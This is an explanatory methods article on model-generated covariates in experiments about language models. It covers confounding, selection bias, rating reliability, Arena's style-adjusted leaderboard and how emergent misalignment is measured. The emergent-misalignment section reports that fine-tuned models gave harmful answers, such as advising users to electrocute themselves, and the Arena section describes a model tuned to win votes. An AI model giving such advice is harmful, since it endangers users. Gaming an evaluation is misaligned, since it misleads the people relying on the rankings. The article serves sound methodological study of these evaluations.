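# Using One Model to Generate Covariates in Experiments About Another Model

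## What a model-generated covariate is and what it is for

A covariate is a variable included in a statistical analysis in addition to the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Analysts mostly add one as a control, so that they can compare cases with similar values of it. A model-generated covariate is one whose values come from a language model. A researcher gives the model a text, asks how well written or how cheerful it is, and records the answer as a measurement. Economists do this with news headlines, earnings calls and medical notes. Researchers who study language models do it with the texts in their experiments. One model, the rater model, scores texts that another, the subject model, reads or chooses between.

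### Why an experiment on a model might need one

In a behavioural experiment on a language model, the researcher varies one thing, the treatment, and records what the model does, the outcome. The effect is the difference in outcome between the treated condition and a comparison condition. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site. They then asked various models to choose between two listings, one with a human-written description and one with a model-written description. Authorship was the treatment and the choice was the outcome. They presented each pair twice, in opposite orders, because several models tend to choose the first listing. GPT-4 chose its own descriptions in 87 or 88% of valid trials, depending on the prompt used to write them.

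That could be a taste for machine prose, or GPT-4 may write better advertisements. Laurito and colleagues raised the second possibility and had research assistants judge pairs without knowing who wrote each text. The assistants picked GPT-4's product description only 28% of the time, which is evidence against the skill explanation for products. For abstracts of scientific papers, they picked GPT-4's version 60% of the time, which the researchers called inconclusive. Length was also a problem, because without a word limit the models wrote abstracts two or three times as long as the originals, so the researchers put a limit in the prompt. The later published version of the study used five models as both writers and choosers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that all five chose the model-written product description more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59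 percentage points.

Texts that differ in authorship often differ in quality or tone as well. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had tried to improve, and they generally found the model's versions clearer and more exciting. They still preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases, so authorship is only loosely linked to these qualities, but the link is enough to confound a comparison of choices that doesn't adjust for them.

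Controlling for quality can remove much of a model's apparent preference for its own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés, removed the opening summary from each, had several models write a new one from the remaining sections, and let the models choose between versions. They treated quality as unobservable and controlled for machine-computed proxies, which were word-count measures of style and tone and scores for how closely a summary matched the rest of the résumé. Adjustment reduced DeepSeek-V3's preference for its own summaries over those of LLaMA 3.3-70B from 69 percentage points to 15.5. The models' preference for their own summaries over human-written ones changed far less, and for the larger models it was still between 67 and 82 points after adjustment. The accuracy of these adjusted figures depends on how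 well the proxies capture quality.

### From a text to a column of numbers

The researcher first needs to define the construct, the property that the rating should capture. "Quality" is too vague by itself. In a funding proposal it might mean the soundness of the plan or the polish of the prose, and unless the researcher specifies which, the rating will depend on how the rater model interprets the word. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that a model given a vague construct may fall back on surface features such as fluency or promotional language. This is a problem when the experiment compares human with model prose, which may well differ in those features. Their remedy, taken from human coding, is to describe each point on the scale with concrete examples.

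The researcher then puts the construct into a prompt. *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) describes GABRIEL, a software package that automates the routine. The researcher names an attribute and defines it in a sentence, for instance by asking how populist a speech's rhetoric is. The package inserts that sentence into a fixed template, sends the prompt to the model once for every text, and returns a spreadsheet with a score from 0 to 100 in each row.

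A model may score the same text differently from run to run, so researchers often average several runs. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested whether models grade a document differently depending on its supposed author, and found that scores varied so little between runs that more than 12 runs per text added little statistical value. Averaging reduces variation between runs but doesn't remove a bias that appears in every run. Camuffo and colleagues therefore also vary the prompt wording and the model, which at least exposes a bias specific to one wording or model.

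In the final dataset, each text has a row with its treatment, outcome and rating, and the researcher regresses the outcome on the treatment and the rating.

### A worked example

Suppose that a subject model chooses among funding proposals. A model wrote some of them (*T* = 1) and people wrote the rest (*T* = 0). Let *Y* measure how strongly the subject model favours a proposal, and let *Q* be the proposal's true quality. Real experiments usually record yes-or-no choices, which call for a slightly different regression, but a continuous *Y* keeps the arithmetic visible:

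*Y* = *bT* + *gQ* + noise

The estimand, the quantity the analysis aims to estimate, is *b*, the effect of authorship on the subject model's favour when quality stays the same. Suppose that *b* = 0, so authorship has no such effect, and that quality affects favour with a weight of *g* = 0.5. Suppose also that model-written proposals are better on average by *d* = 1 and that quality has a variance of 1 within each group, so the group means differ by one within-group standard deviation.

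A researcher who ignores quality compares the average *Y* of human proposals with that of model proposals. If human proposals have an average quality of 0 and model proposals an average of 1, the averages of *Y* are 0 and 0.5. The subject model appears to favour machine authorship by 0.5, but the entire difference is due to quality.

Regression control subtracts the part of the gap that quality accounts for. Within either group, a proposal that is one unit better gets 0.5 more favour. The groups differ by one unit of quality, so quality alone predicts a gap of 0.5:

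adjusted effect = raw gap in *Y* − (slope of *Y* on quality within groups) × (gap in average quality) = 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0

The analysis would recover the right answer if the regression included true quality, but the researcher has only a rating. Both terms of the subtraction, the slope and the gap, therefore come from that rating, and an error in it can distort either one.

### Bias, variance and reliability

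An estimate can be wrong because of chance in the sampling, which statisticians call variance, or because the method is systematically off, which they call bias. Suppose the noise in the worked example also has a variance of 1. With 100 proposals in each group, the unadjusted estimate is centered on 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.16. With 10,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.016 but the estimate is still centered on 0.5, so the extra data make the researcher more certain of an effect that does not exist.

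Covariates can also reduce the variance of the estimated effect. If the researcher assigns the treatment at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide which proposals get a "written by AI" label, labelled and unlabelled proposals have the same quality on average, so there is no confounding to remove. A quality rating then only accounts for some of the noise in *Y*, and the main harm from a poor rating is a less precise estimate. The problems discussed next arise when the rating has to remove bias.

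Researchers usually judge a rating by its reliability, the share of its variance that reflects real differences in the construct. If the rater model's scores equal true quality plus random error with a variance of 0.25, the reliability within each group is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The adjustment depends on this within-group figure, called the conditional reliability. Reliability computed over all proposals together is slightly higher (0.83 with groups of equal size), because the quality gap between the groups then counts as signal.

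Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that controlling for an unreliable measure of a confounder can leave a spurious correlation behind. In their textbook example, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise with the heat, and over 120 simulated days the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. With the ratings as the control, 92% of 10,000 simulations found a spurious link between ice cream and drowning. Larger samples made such false findings more frequent. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a different kind of model, where a noisy control removed part of the bias and the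 rest did not shrink as the sample grew.

Experimenters usually know authorship exactly, and in that case a more reliable quality rating always leaves less bias, as long as its error is random. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives were most frequent at middling reliability, but *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* reworks the derivation without assuming that the treatment and the confounder are equally reliable, and traces the pattern to that assumption.

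### A rating as outcome and a rating as control

Rater models more often supply the outcome of a study than a control. *Same Text, Different Filename* uses the score as its outcome, keeping the text fixed and changing the label to test whether the grade changes. Errors in the scores then directly affect the result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a minimal case in which a model's scores are too high by δ/2 in one group and too low by δ/2 in the other. The errors average zero over the whole sample, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ.

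The same rating error affects the estimate differently when the rating is a control instead of the outcome. Suppose the rater model in the worked example scores every model-written proposal 0.2 too high and is otherwise perfect. If the rating were the outcome, the estimated advantage of model-written proposals would rise by 0.2. When the rating is a control, the error raises the measured quality gap to 1.2. The regression then subtracts 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 from a raw gap of 0.5, so the estimated effect of authorship becomes −0.1 and the subject model appears biased against machine authors.

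Random error in an outcome adds noise without changing the average difference between the groups, but in a control it weakens the adjustment, so part of the spurious 0.5 remains. A rater that is good enough for measuring outcomes may therefore be too noisy for measuring controls, and accuracy figures from one use do not apply to the other.

### How social scientists came to use machine ratings, and to distrust them

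Camuffo and colleagues trace the practice to researchers who counted words from fixed lists to measure qualities such as the optimism of a company's statements. Researchers later used classifiers that learned a category from examples labelled by people, and methods that grouped texts by topic without labels. Each new classifier needed its own training data, whereas a language model needs only an instruction in ordinary words.

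Asirvatham and colleagues estimate that rating 240 State of the Union speeches on ten attributes would cost about $2,600 with human readers at $15 an hour, and between $0.14 and $3.46 with the GPT-5 models. For 100,000 church sermons, the estimates are about $700,000 with human readers and $43 to $1,083 with the models. Using a model also ensures that the same question is asked in the same words for every text, whereas human readers get tired and the team can change. In tests on more than 1,000 tasks with human labels, they found GPT's ratings generally indistinguishable from people's and largely insensitive to the wording of the prompt. OpenAI funded the work and employs the lead author.

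Economists who used such labels in regressions have reported less encouraging results. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts per model, and related the labels to stock returns. Changing the model or prompt changed the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its direction. Duan and Pelger, in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, did a similar test with 12 model-prompt pairs. On average, two pairs agreed on 83% of headlines, but the estimated effect of sentiment ranged from 0.083 to 0.226. After they corrected the estimate using human labels for about 5% of the data, it was 0.312, higher than any of the 12 earlier estimates.

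These results are compatible with the optimistic ones, because a model's ratings can match people's on most texts and still contain errors that correlate with the treatment or the outcome. Agreement rates do not reveal this correlation. Ludwig and colleagues point out that econometricians knew this about survey data by the 1990s. Their remedy, which is also old, is to collect careful human measurements for a small subsample and use them to correct the estimate.

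Most of this literature, including the papers reviewed in *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026), deals with estimating the effect of a machine-made variable. In *Regression with Many Generated Controls*, Christensen and Vebman (2026) study the case where the variable is only a control. One of their examples compares surgery with radiation for cancer patients. Sicker patients may receive different treatment, so the analyst must control for severity, which a language model could rate from each patient's record. They doubt that human labels can always establish how severe a case is, since doctors may disagree about what "severity" means. They propose combining many ratings from different prompts, models or invented doctor personas. Under certain conditions, this recovers the true treatment effect without human labels. One condition is that what the ratings have in common is enough to account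 for the confounding, and no number of ratings can confirm that.

### What to ask of a model-generated covariate

A reader who meets the phrase "controlling for quality, as rated by a language model" can put some fairly specific questions to the study:

- Does the estimand call for holding this property fixed? The chatbot leaderboard Arena, for instance, can adjust its rankings for the sentiment of the answers, and the adjusted ranking no longer shows simply which chatbot people like best.
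- How much of the variation in ratings within each condition reflects the construct? A reliability for the pooled texts, or for some public benchmark, is a poor substitute.
- Would the rater model score a human text and a model text of equal quality alike?
- How close is the rater to the subject? In the study of task preferences by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, each subject model labelled the very questions it was choosing between.
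- Who supplied the reference ratings, on which texts, and did the researchers use them to correct the estimate or only to report an agreement rate?
- Does the estimated effect of the treatment hold up under another prompt and another rater?
- Could the researchers have fixed or varied the property in the texts themselves, and so done without the rating?

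## Deciding whether a rated property should be controlled for

Whether an analyst should control for a rated property depends on why it differs between experimental conditions. Even a perfectly accurate quality score can show that model-written proposals are better than human ones, but not why, so the analyst can't decide from the score alone whether to control for quality.

### Confounders, mediators and selection

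Researchers often sketch such explanations as diagrams in which an arrow from A to B means that A affects B. Take the funding proposals from the worked example, and suppose that teams with strong projects are quicker to let a model do the writing. Quality then affects both authorship and the subject model's favour:

authorship ← quality → favour

Quality is a confounder here because it affects the outcome and is associated with the treatment but isn't caused by it. Giving a particular project to a model would not change how much the subject model favours it, so adjusting for quality gives the right answer by removing the indirect association between authorship and favour.

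Now suppose that a researcher takes a pile of projects, tosses a coin for each, and has a model write the proposal whenever the coin lands heads. The model is the better writer, again by *d* = 1:

authorship → quality → favour

Quality is now a mediator, a property that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the outcome. The numbers are the same as before, with a raw gap of 0.5 and an adjusted gap of 0, but the raw gap is now a real effect, because an applicant who switches to a model gains 0.5. The adjusted gap measures only whether the subject model favours machine authorship beyond the effect of better writing. A funder worried about applicants who can't afford a good model needs the raw gap, and a researcher looking for a bias towards machine text needs the adjusted one. Because the data look the same whether quality is a confounder or a mediator, no statistic computed from them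 can distinguish the two. The researcher has to know how the proposals were produced. In the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, for instance, GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, so their quality was a result of its authorship.

Researchers may also use the rating to decide which data to keep in the analysis. Suppose half the applicants have a strong track record, and the subject model gives them a favour score of 1 and everyone else 0, regardless of whether a human or a model wrote the proposal. Among all proposals, the human-written and model-written groups both average 0.5. The researcher then discards proposals rated as poor quality. All the model-written proposals pass the cut, but a human-written one passes only if the applicant is strong. The remaining human-written proposals average 1 and the model-written ones still average 0.5, so the subject model appears biased against model-written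 proposals by 0.5, even though authorship doesn't affect its scores.

authorship → passing the cut ← track record → favour

Authorship and track record were unrelated until the researcher selected on something that both influence, which statisticians call a collider. The selection made them related even though the quality rating was correct for every proposal. Controlling for a mediator in a regression carries a similar risk. If a human-written proposal is as good as a model-written one even though the model is the better writer, the human's project probably had some other advantage, and the subject model may respond to that advantage directly. Random error in the ratings is a separate problem, and removing it would fix neither bias.

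It helps to ask whether the property was fixed before the treatment, because if it was, the treatment can't have caused it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on safe advice, and the harmful answers seemed to vanish after only 40 examples. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Length was a feature of the data before training began, so holding it fixed was clearly right. The decision is harder in the next two cases, where the treated model produced the rated text.

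### Tone on the Arena leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The treatment is which chatbot answers, and the outcome is the vote. The choice of chatbot affects the answer's length, formatting and tone, which may in turn affect the vote.

On 28 August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research organisation then behind the site, published a version of the ranking that adjusted for style. The method, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe it, starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. They added style terms:

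*P*(left answer wins) = σ(β<sub>left</sub> − β<sub>right</sub> + *γ* · *z*)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, *z* lists the differences in style between the two answers, and *γ* holds the weight that voters give to each difference. For length, the difference is the gap in tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by the two answers' total, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by about 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. The regression estimates the strengths and the style weights together, so each β reflects how a chatbot would do against an opponent with the same style. Length mattered far more than formatting. With style controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

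Measuring tone requires a rater model, unlike counting tokens. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a 2025 post, added the number of emojis and a tone label from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to the regression. Gemini assigned each chat log one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Its instructions were to judge only the chatbot's side of the conversation and to ignore how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, and "neutral" meant calm and factual with minimal emotion.

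When Arena controlled for tone, emojis and the earlier style features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which writes more soberly, rose noticeably. When Arena left out the formatting features, a positive tone still had a strong positive effect on votes. Very positive answers won 78% of the time against negative ones and 64% against neutral ones. Neutral answers lost to answers of every other tone except negative.

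The Llama result is the best argument for treating tone as a nuisance variable. Meta had entered a different model from the one it released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". If a developer can gain votes by making a chatbot more cheerful, a reader who wants to know which chatbot gives better information has good reason to control for tone.

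Other win rates suggest that tone is part of what users want from a chatbot. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this is probably because some users ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and favor the chatbot that delivers it. A chatbot that can tell when a user wants to be insulted is following instructions well, and it gets less credit for that in a ranking that holds tone fixed.

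The two rankings therefore estimate different things:

- **The preference for answers as delivered.** How often would voters choose chatbot A over chatbot B when each answers in its own tone? This is the total effect of switching chatbots, and it's what someone choosing a chatbot for the public would want to know.
- **The preference at equal tone.** How often would voters choose A over B if both answers had the same tone and were otherwise unchanged? This suits a reader who regards tone as packaging.

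The equal-tone ranking also requires the assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both tone and votes, which the as-delivered ranking does not. Arena acknowledges that this assumption may fail, since positive answers may also tend to be better answers. Suppose a chatbot sounds warm and confident when it has solved the user's problem and flat when it hasn't. Its warm answers win partly because they are correct, but the regression attributes those wins to warmth and lowers the chatbot's estimated strength. Li and colleagues give a similar example for length: writing out the reasoning makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. They concede that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation", and planned randomised trials of length and formatting to get around the problem. Researchers who study persuasion must likewise decide whether to control for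 the number of factual claims in a message.

The choice of estimand can change which model ranks first. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model, then asked people to compare these chatbots with NVIDIA's own. On the answers as delivered, NVIDIA's chatbot led the best of the ten chatbots by 1,182 points to 1,161. With length and formatting held fixed, the two were about level, at 1,095 and 1,094. *RSI Arena* reports both results, and both are correct.

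The second round of training is a reason to doubt that length is only a matter of style. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trailed NVIDIA's by 207 points after adjustment for style. After further training on people's votes, it trailed by 35, and its median answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508. The adjustment should have removed any gain due to length alone. The training may have improved the answers in other ways, but a 61-token answer also has little room for substance, and a regression can't fully separate those improvements from the benefit of having more room.

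### What Arena adjusts for now

Arena's leaderboard has adjusted for style by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, who reproduced the method in October 2026. They list four features: length, headers, list items and bold text. These don't include tone or emoji count, so the default ranking still credits a chatbot for a pleasant manner but not for a long answer. That choice is defensible, but readers need to know about it to interpret the ranking. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data. Outsiders can therefore fit the regression with different controls.

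Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two additions that are much easier to justify. Since March 2026, Arena had been turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles between two chatbots. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left and chatbots from the same company as the chatbot that had written the earlier turns. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each bias. A chatbot's answer can't affect its place on the screen or who wrote the earlier turns, so neither is a mediator, and few people would count appearing on the left as part of a chatbot's quality.

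The same changelog describes a selection problem that Arena found in its own scores. Its leaderboard for AI agents scored how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command and whether it fixed a mistake right after a user's correction. Both scores counted only the occasions when something had gone wrong, and the agent's own ability determined how many there were. An agent that rarely failed got no credit for it, and its few failures may have come on the hardest commands. Arena replaced both scores in September and October 2026. It now counts failures per command and judges every turn that can be judged, including those where the agent was right the first time.

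### The coherence filter in emergent misalignment research

Research on emergent misalignment routinely selects data in this way. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small dataset, using only insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to users to electrocute themselves. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow material.

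Most of them measure it with the same procedure. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) follows it closely. The fine-tuned model answers each of eight open questions many times (50 in Saxena's case). The questions are harmless; in one, the user just says that they're bored. A judge model then gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. Many studies then divide the number of misaligned answers by the number of coherent ones, which excludes incoherent answers from the calculation.

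The filter makes sense because researchers don't want to count a broken model as a malicious one. Fine-tuning can produce either kind, and a broken model may write rambling or meaningless text. A judge may give that text a low alignment score even though it recommends nothing harmful.

Filtering by coherence is a problem because fine-tuning, the treatment, affects coherence. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 1,000 answers, the filter drops 300 as incoherent, and 100 of the remaining 700 are misaligned. The reported rate is 14.3%, but the rate for all 1,000 answers could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the dropped answers was misaligned, to 40%, if all of them were.

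The difference matters most when comparing models. Suppose a second model also gives 100 misaligned answers out of 1,000 but stays coherent throughout. Its reported rate is 10%, so the first model looks worse by more than four points, although both gave the same number of coherent, misaligned answers. This can easily happen if some questions are riskier than others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested several fine-tuned models on the standard eight questions. It found that three questions never produced a misaligned answer and that one accounted for most of the misalignment. With 1,000 answers spread evenly across the questions, those three would supply 375. If all 300 incoherent answers came from them, filtering those answers out would raise the rate from 10% to 14.3% with no increase in misaligned answers.

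Losses of this size occur. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The share of coherent answers fell on average for every model, by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 23 for Ministral-3-14B, but by only 0.1 for Qwen3.8-27B. They warn that where coherence drops substantially, the measured misalignment comes from a "smaller and possibly skewed subset" of the answers. Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence but showed only a moderate increase in misalignment, so misalignment doesn't simply rise with lost coherence, and no single correction would suit every model.

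They also trained a control model for 12 of the 13 datasets, using the same prompts with harmless answers, and found almost no increase in misalignment. This is good evidence that neither the evaluation prompts nor fine-tuning itself produced the effect. But it doesn't remove the selection problem unless the control models lose about as much coherence as the misaligned ones.

### Scoring the same answers again

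Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested how far the measured rate depends on the scoring. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 exchanges that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture but contained nothing harmful. They then scored one fixed set of its answers in several ways:

| Judge and method | A score on the threshold doesn't count | A score on the threshold counts |
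|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single score | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | 8.0% | 12.9% |

The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% for the same answers. The threshold matters so much because judges tend to give round scores. In one set of 2,100 answers, Nadaf found that the judge had used only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five, and that 20 and 30 made up more than four fifths of the total. With a threshold of 30, the result depends heavily on how answers that score exactly 30 are classified. The weighted average avoids this problem because it combines all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, and so is rarely a whole number, but it can't remove the disagreement between judges.

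The taste experiment also provides a baseline. With weighted scores, 54 of the model's 918 coherent answers were misaligned, or 5.9%. A second harmless dataset, 200 ordinary questions with accurate answers on the theme of excrement, produced 47 of 1,039, or 4.5%. An earlier study had reported 4% for a model fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code, so a rate of a few percent is weak evidence that malicious training data had any special effect. Domingues and colleagues' harmless controls had much lower rates, probably because their data were less strange and their training was less intense, with a tenth of the learning rate and one pass through the data instead of three. A baseline should therefore match both the strangeness of the data and the intensity of the training.

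Even these baselines depend on the filter. Each model gave 1,200 answers, and the filter removed 282 from the first model and 161 from the second. If the rates are calculated over all answers, they are 4.5% and 3.9%. The gap between the models shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.6, so more than half of it came from the filter dropping more of the first model's answers. Gupta and colleagues advise treating such rates as relative rather than absolute measures. That is sound advice for differences between judges, but a relative comparison is still misleading if the filter removes different shares of each model's answers.

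### The case for keeping the filter

Nadaf gives the strongest recent defence of the filter. Without a minimum for coherence, he argues, the misalignment rate would rise whenever fluency fell, and "we would be measuring fluency instead". In an experiment that directly supports this, he added a random pattern, at increasing strength, to the internal activity of an unmodified model. At low strengths the answers were normal and had an average alignment score of about 95, but at high strengths none of them was coherent and the average fell to between 14 and 21, well below the cut-off of 30. The random pattern had no harmful content, so a study without a filter would have counted gibberish as severe misalignment.

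When Nadaf instead added a pattern linked to reckless behaviour, misalignment rose with the dose to 45.4%, and 98.1% of the answers were still coherent. At the next dose, only 4.7% were coherent, and his main misalignment rate fell to 5.4%. That rate counts an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent, but keeps incoherent answers in the total. It is averaged over prompts, so it can be slightly higher than the overall share of coherent answers. The rate fell because most answers became incoherent, so the drop isn't evidence that the model had recovered. Among the answers that were still coherent, 87.4% were misaligned, although this figure is based on only about 33 of 700 answers.

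In the same study, all the fine-tuned models' answers in the main experiments were coherent, so the filter removed none and could not introduce selection bias. The risk of bias depends on how many answers the filter removes and whether that number differs between conditions, and both are easy to report. Nadaf reports coherence beside every rate and gives the results with and without the incoherent answers in the total.

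A study can keep the benefit of the filter without discarding data by classifying every answer as coherent and misaligned, coherent and not misaligned, or incoherent. In the example of 1,000 answers, the shares are 10%, 60% and 30%. Comparing these shares across conditions shows whether fine-tuning made the model more harmful, less coherent or both. The 40% upper limit is probably far too high, because it assumes that every incoherent answer would have been harmful if it had been coherent. But the judge's alignment scores for the incoherent answers can't narrow the range, because gibberish produced by Nadaf's random pattern scored equally low.

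## Why random rating error leaves confounding behind

Suppose the researcher has established that each project was strong or weak before anyone chose who would write its proposal. Quality is then a confounder, and the analysis should control for it. Suppose also that the rater model has no bias and its scores are too high or too low at random. Controlling for these scores still removes only part of the confounding.

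### What the regression subtracts

The rating is true quality plus an error:

*W* = *Q* + *u*

The simplest assumption is classical measurement error, where *u* averages zero and is unrelated to quality, authorship and everything else that affects the subject model's favour. The conditional reliability *r* is then the variance of *Q* within a condition divided by the variance of *W* in the same condition.

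Regression control starts from the raw gap in favour, *b* + *gd*, and subtracts the slope of favour on the rating times the gap in average rating. Because the error averages zero in both groups, the gap in average rating is still *d*. But the slope becomes flatter, because the error spreads the ratings out within each group without affecting favour:

slope = *g* × variance of *Q* / (variance of *Q* + variance of *u*) = *gr*

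The subtraction therefore removes too little:

adjusted effect = (*b* + *gd*) − *gr* × *d* = *b* + *gd*(1 − *r*)

The term *gd*(1 − *r*) is the residual confounding. It is zero if quality has no effect on favour, if the groups are equally good or if the rating is perfect. It doesn't depend on sample size.

In the worked example, *b* = 0, *g* = 0.5 and *d* = 1. If the error has a variance of 0.5, *r* is 1/1.5, or 2/3. The coefficient on the rating shrinks from 0.5 to 0.333, and authorship appears to have an effect of 0.167.

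| Variance of the rating error | Conditional reliability | Coefficient on the rating | Spurious effect of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Comparing proposals with equal ratings shows where the 0.167 comes from. If a human-written and a model-written proposal both score 1, their expected true quality still differs. Human-written proposals average 0, so a score of 1 is high for that group and probably includes some positive error, and the expected true quality is only 0.67. Model-written proposals average 1, so the expected true quality is 1. This difference of a third of a unit in expected quality produces a difference of 0.167 in favour. A researcher who matches pairs on their ratings instead of running a regression therefore has the same problem.

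### Larger samples make the false finding more certain

With outcome noise of variance 1 and groups of equal size, the estimate in the worked example is centred on 0.167 at every sample size. Only its standard error shrinks:

| Proposals in total | Standard error | Chance of a statistically significant effect at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.16 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | almost 100% |

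With 10,000 proposals, the researcher would typically report an effect of 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.21, even though the true effect is zero.

Samples of this size are easy to get when the participants are language models. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, collected 110,571 responses from 12 models in an audit of essay scoring, more than any panel of human raters could have produced. In a study with a few hundred human participants, sampling error is often large enough to hide a modest bias. Sampling error shrinks as trials are added, so the rating has to be more reliable to keep the bias small by comparison. In the worked example, keeping the bias below half a standard error requires a conditional reliability of about 0.84 with 200 proposals and about 0.98 with 10,000.

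### Why noise in a control is not conservative

If a regression has only one predictor and it contains classical measurement error, its estimated coefficient is the true one multiplied by the predictor's reliability, as *When Predictions Become Regressors* explains. The error weakens the finding, so the real effect is probably larger. Researchers often assume that measurement error always has this effect. In the worked example, it does shrink the coefficient on the quality rating, but the authorship coefficient in the same regression picks up the influence of quality that the rating misses.

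Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, warn that familiarity with the single-predictor case can give analysts a false sense of security. They recount a dispute over Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children. Early analyses controlled for families' socioeconomic status and found that children who had attended a short summer version of the programme did worse on a test than children who had not attended Head Start, which suggested that it did harm. Critics replied in 1970 that the measure of socioeconomic status contained error, so controlling for it could not fully remove the differences between the groups. Reanalyses that allowed for the error ruled out harm, but disagreement remained over whether the data showed that the summer version benefited White children.

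Residual confounding can also reverse the sign of a real effect. If the subject model in the worked example has a slight bias against machine authorship, with *b* = −0.1, the regression gives −0.1 + 0.167 = 0.067, an apparent bias in favour of it. Brunner and Austin simulated a more extreme case, in which a control with reliability 0.5 correlated at 0.9 with the predictor of interest. When the predictor's true effect was more negative than about −0.76, the test tended to find a negative effect. As the true effect moved from there toward zero, the test increasingly found a significant positive one.

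### How often simulated studies go wrong

Brunner and Austin also prove that the false-positive rate of the usual test approaches 100% as the sample grows, except in special cases such as a confounder unrelated to the outcome. Their general formula for the bias, which allows for error in both variables, gives the same 0.167 for the worked example. To study samples of ordinary size, they simulated 7,500 combinations of sample size, reliability, correlation and distribution, with 10,000 datasets for each.

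In the printed results, the confounder and the tested predictor both have a reliability of 0.90, which social scientists would consider very good. When the confounder explained a quarter of the variation in the outcome and had a correlation of 0.75 with the predictor, the false positive rate rose from 6% with 50 observations to 41% with 1,000. When the confounder explained three quarters of the variation, the rate rose from 17% to 99.6%. (The manuscript's table labels the correlation 0.4, but the description of the design lists 0.75, and only 0.75 fits the rates.) When the confounder and the predictor were uncorrelated, the rate stayed at about 5%, as it should.

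Westfall and Yarkoni calculated false-positive rates for conditions typical of different fields. The tested predictor had no effect of its own, and the confounder had the same correlation with the predictor as with the outcome:

| Sample size | Correlation | False positives at reliability 0.4 | False positives at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
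| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The false positive rates rise down the table even though the confounding gets weaker. These rates are for a tested predictor that is as noisy as the control. In an experiment the treatment is usually known exactly, and Brunner and Austin's simulations indicate that false positives are more frequent when the tested predictor has no measurement error.

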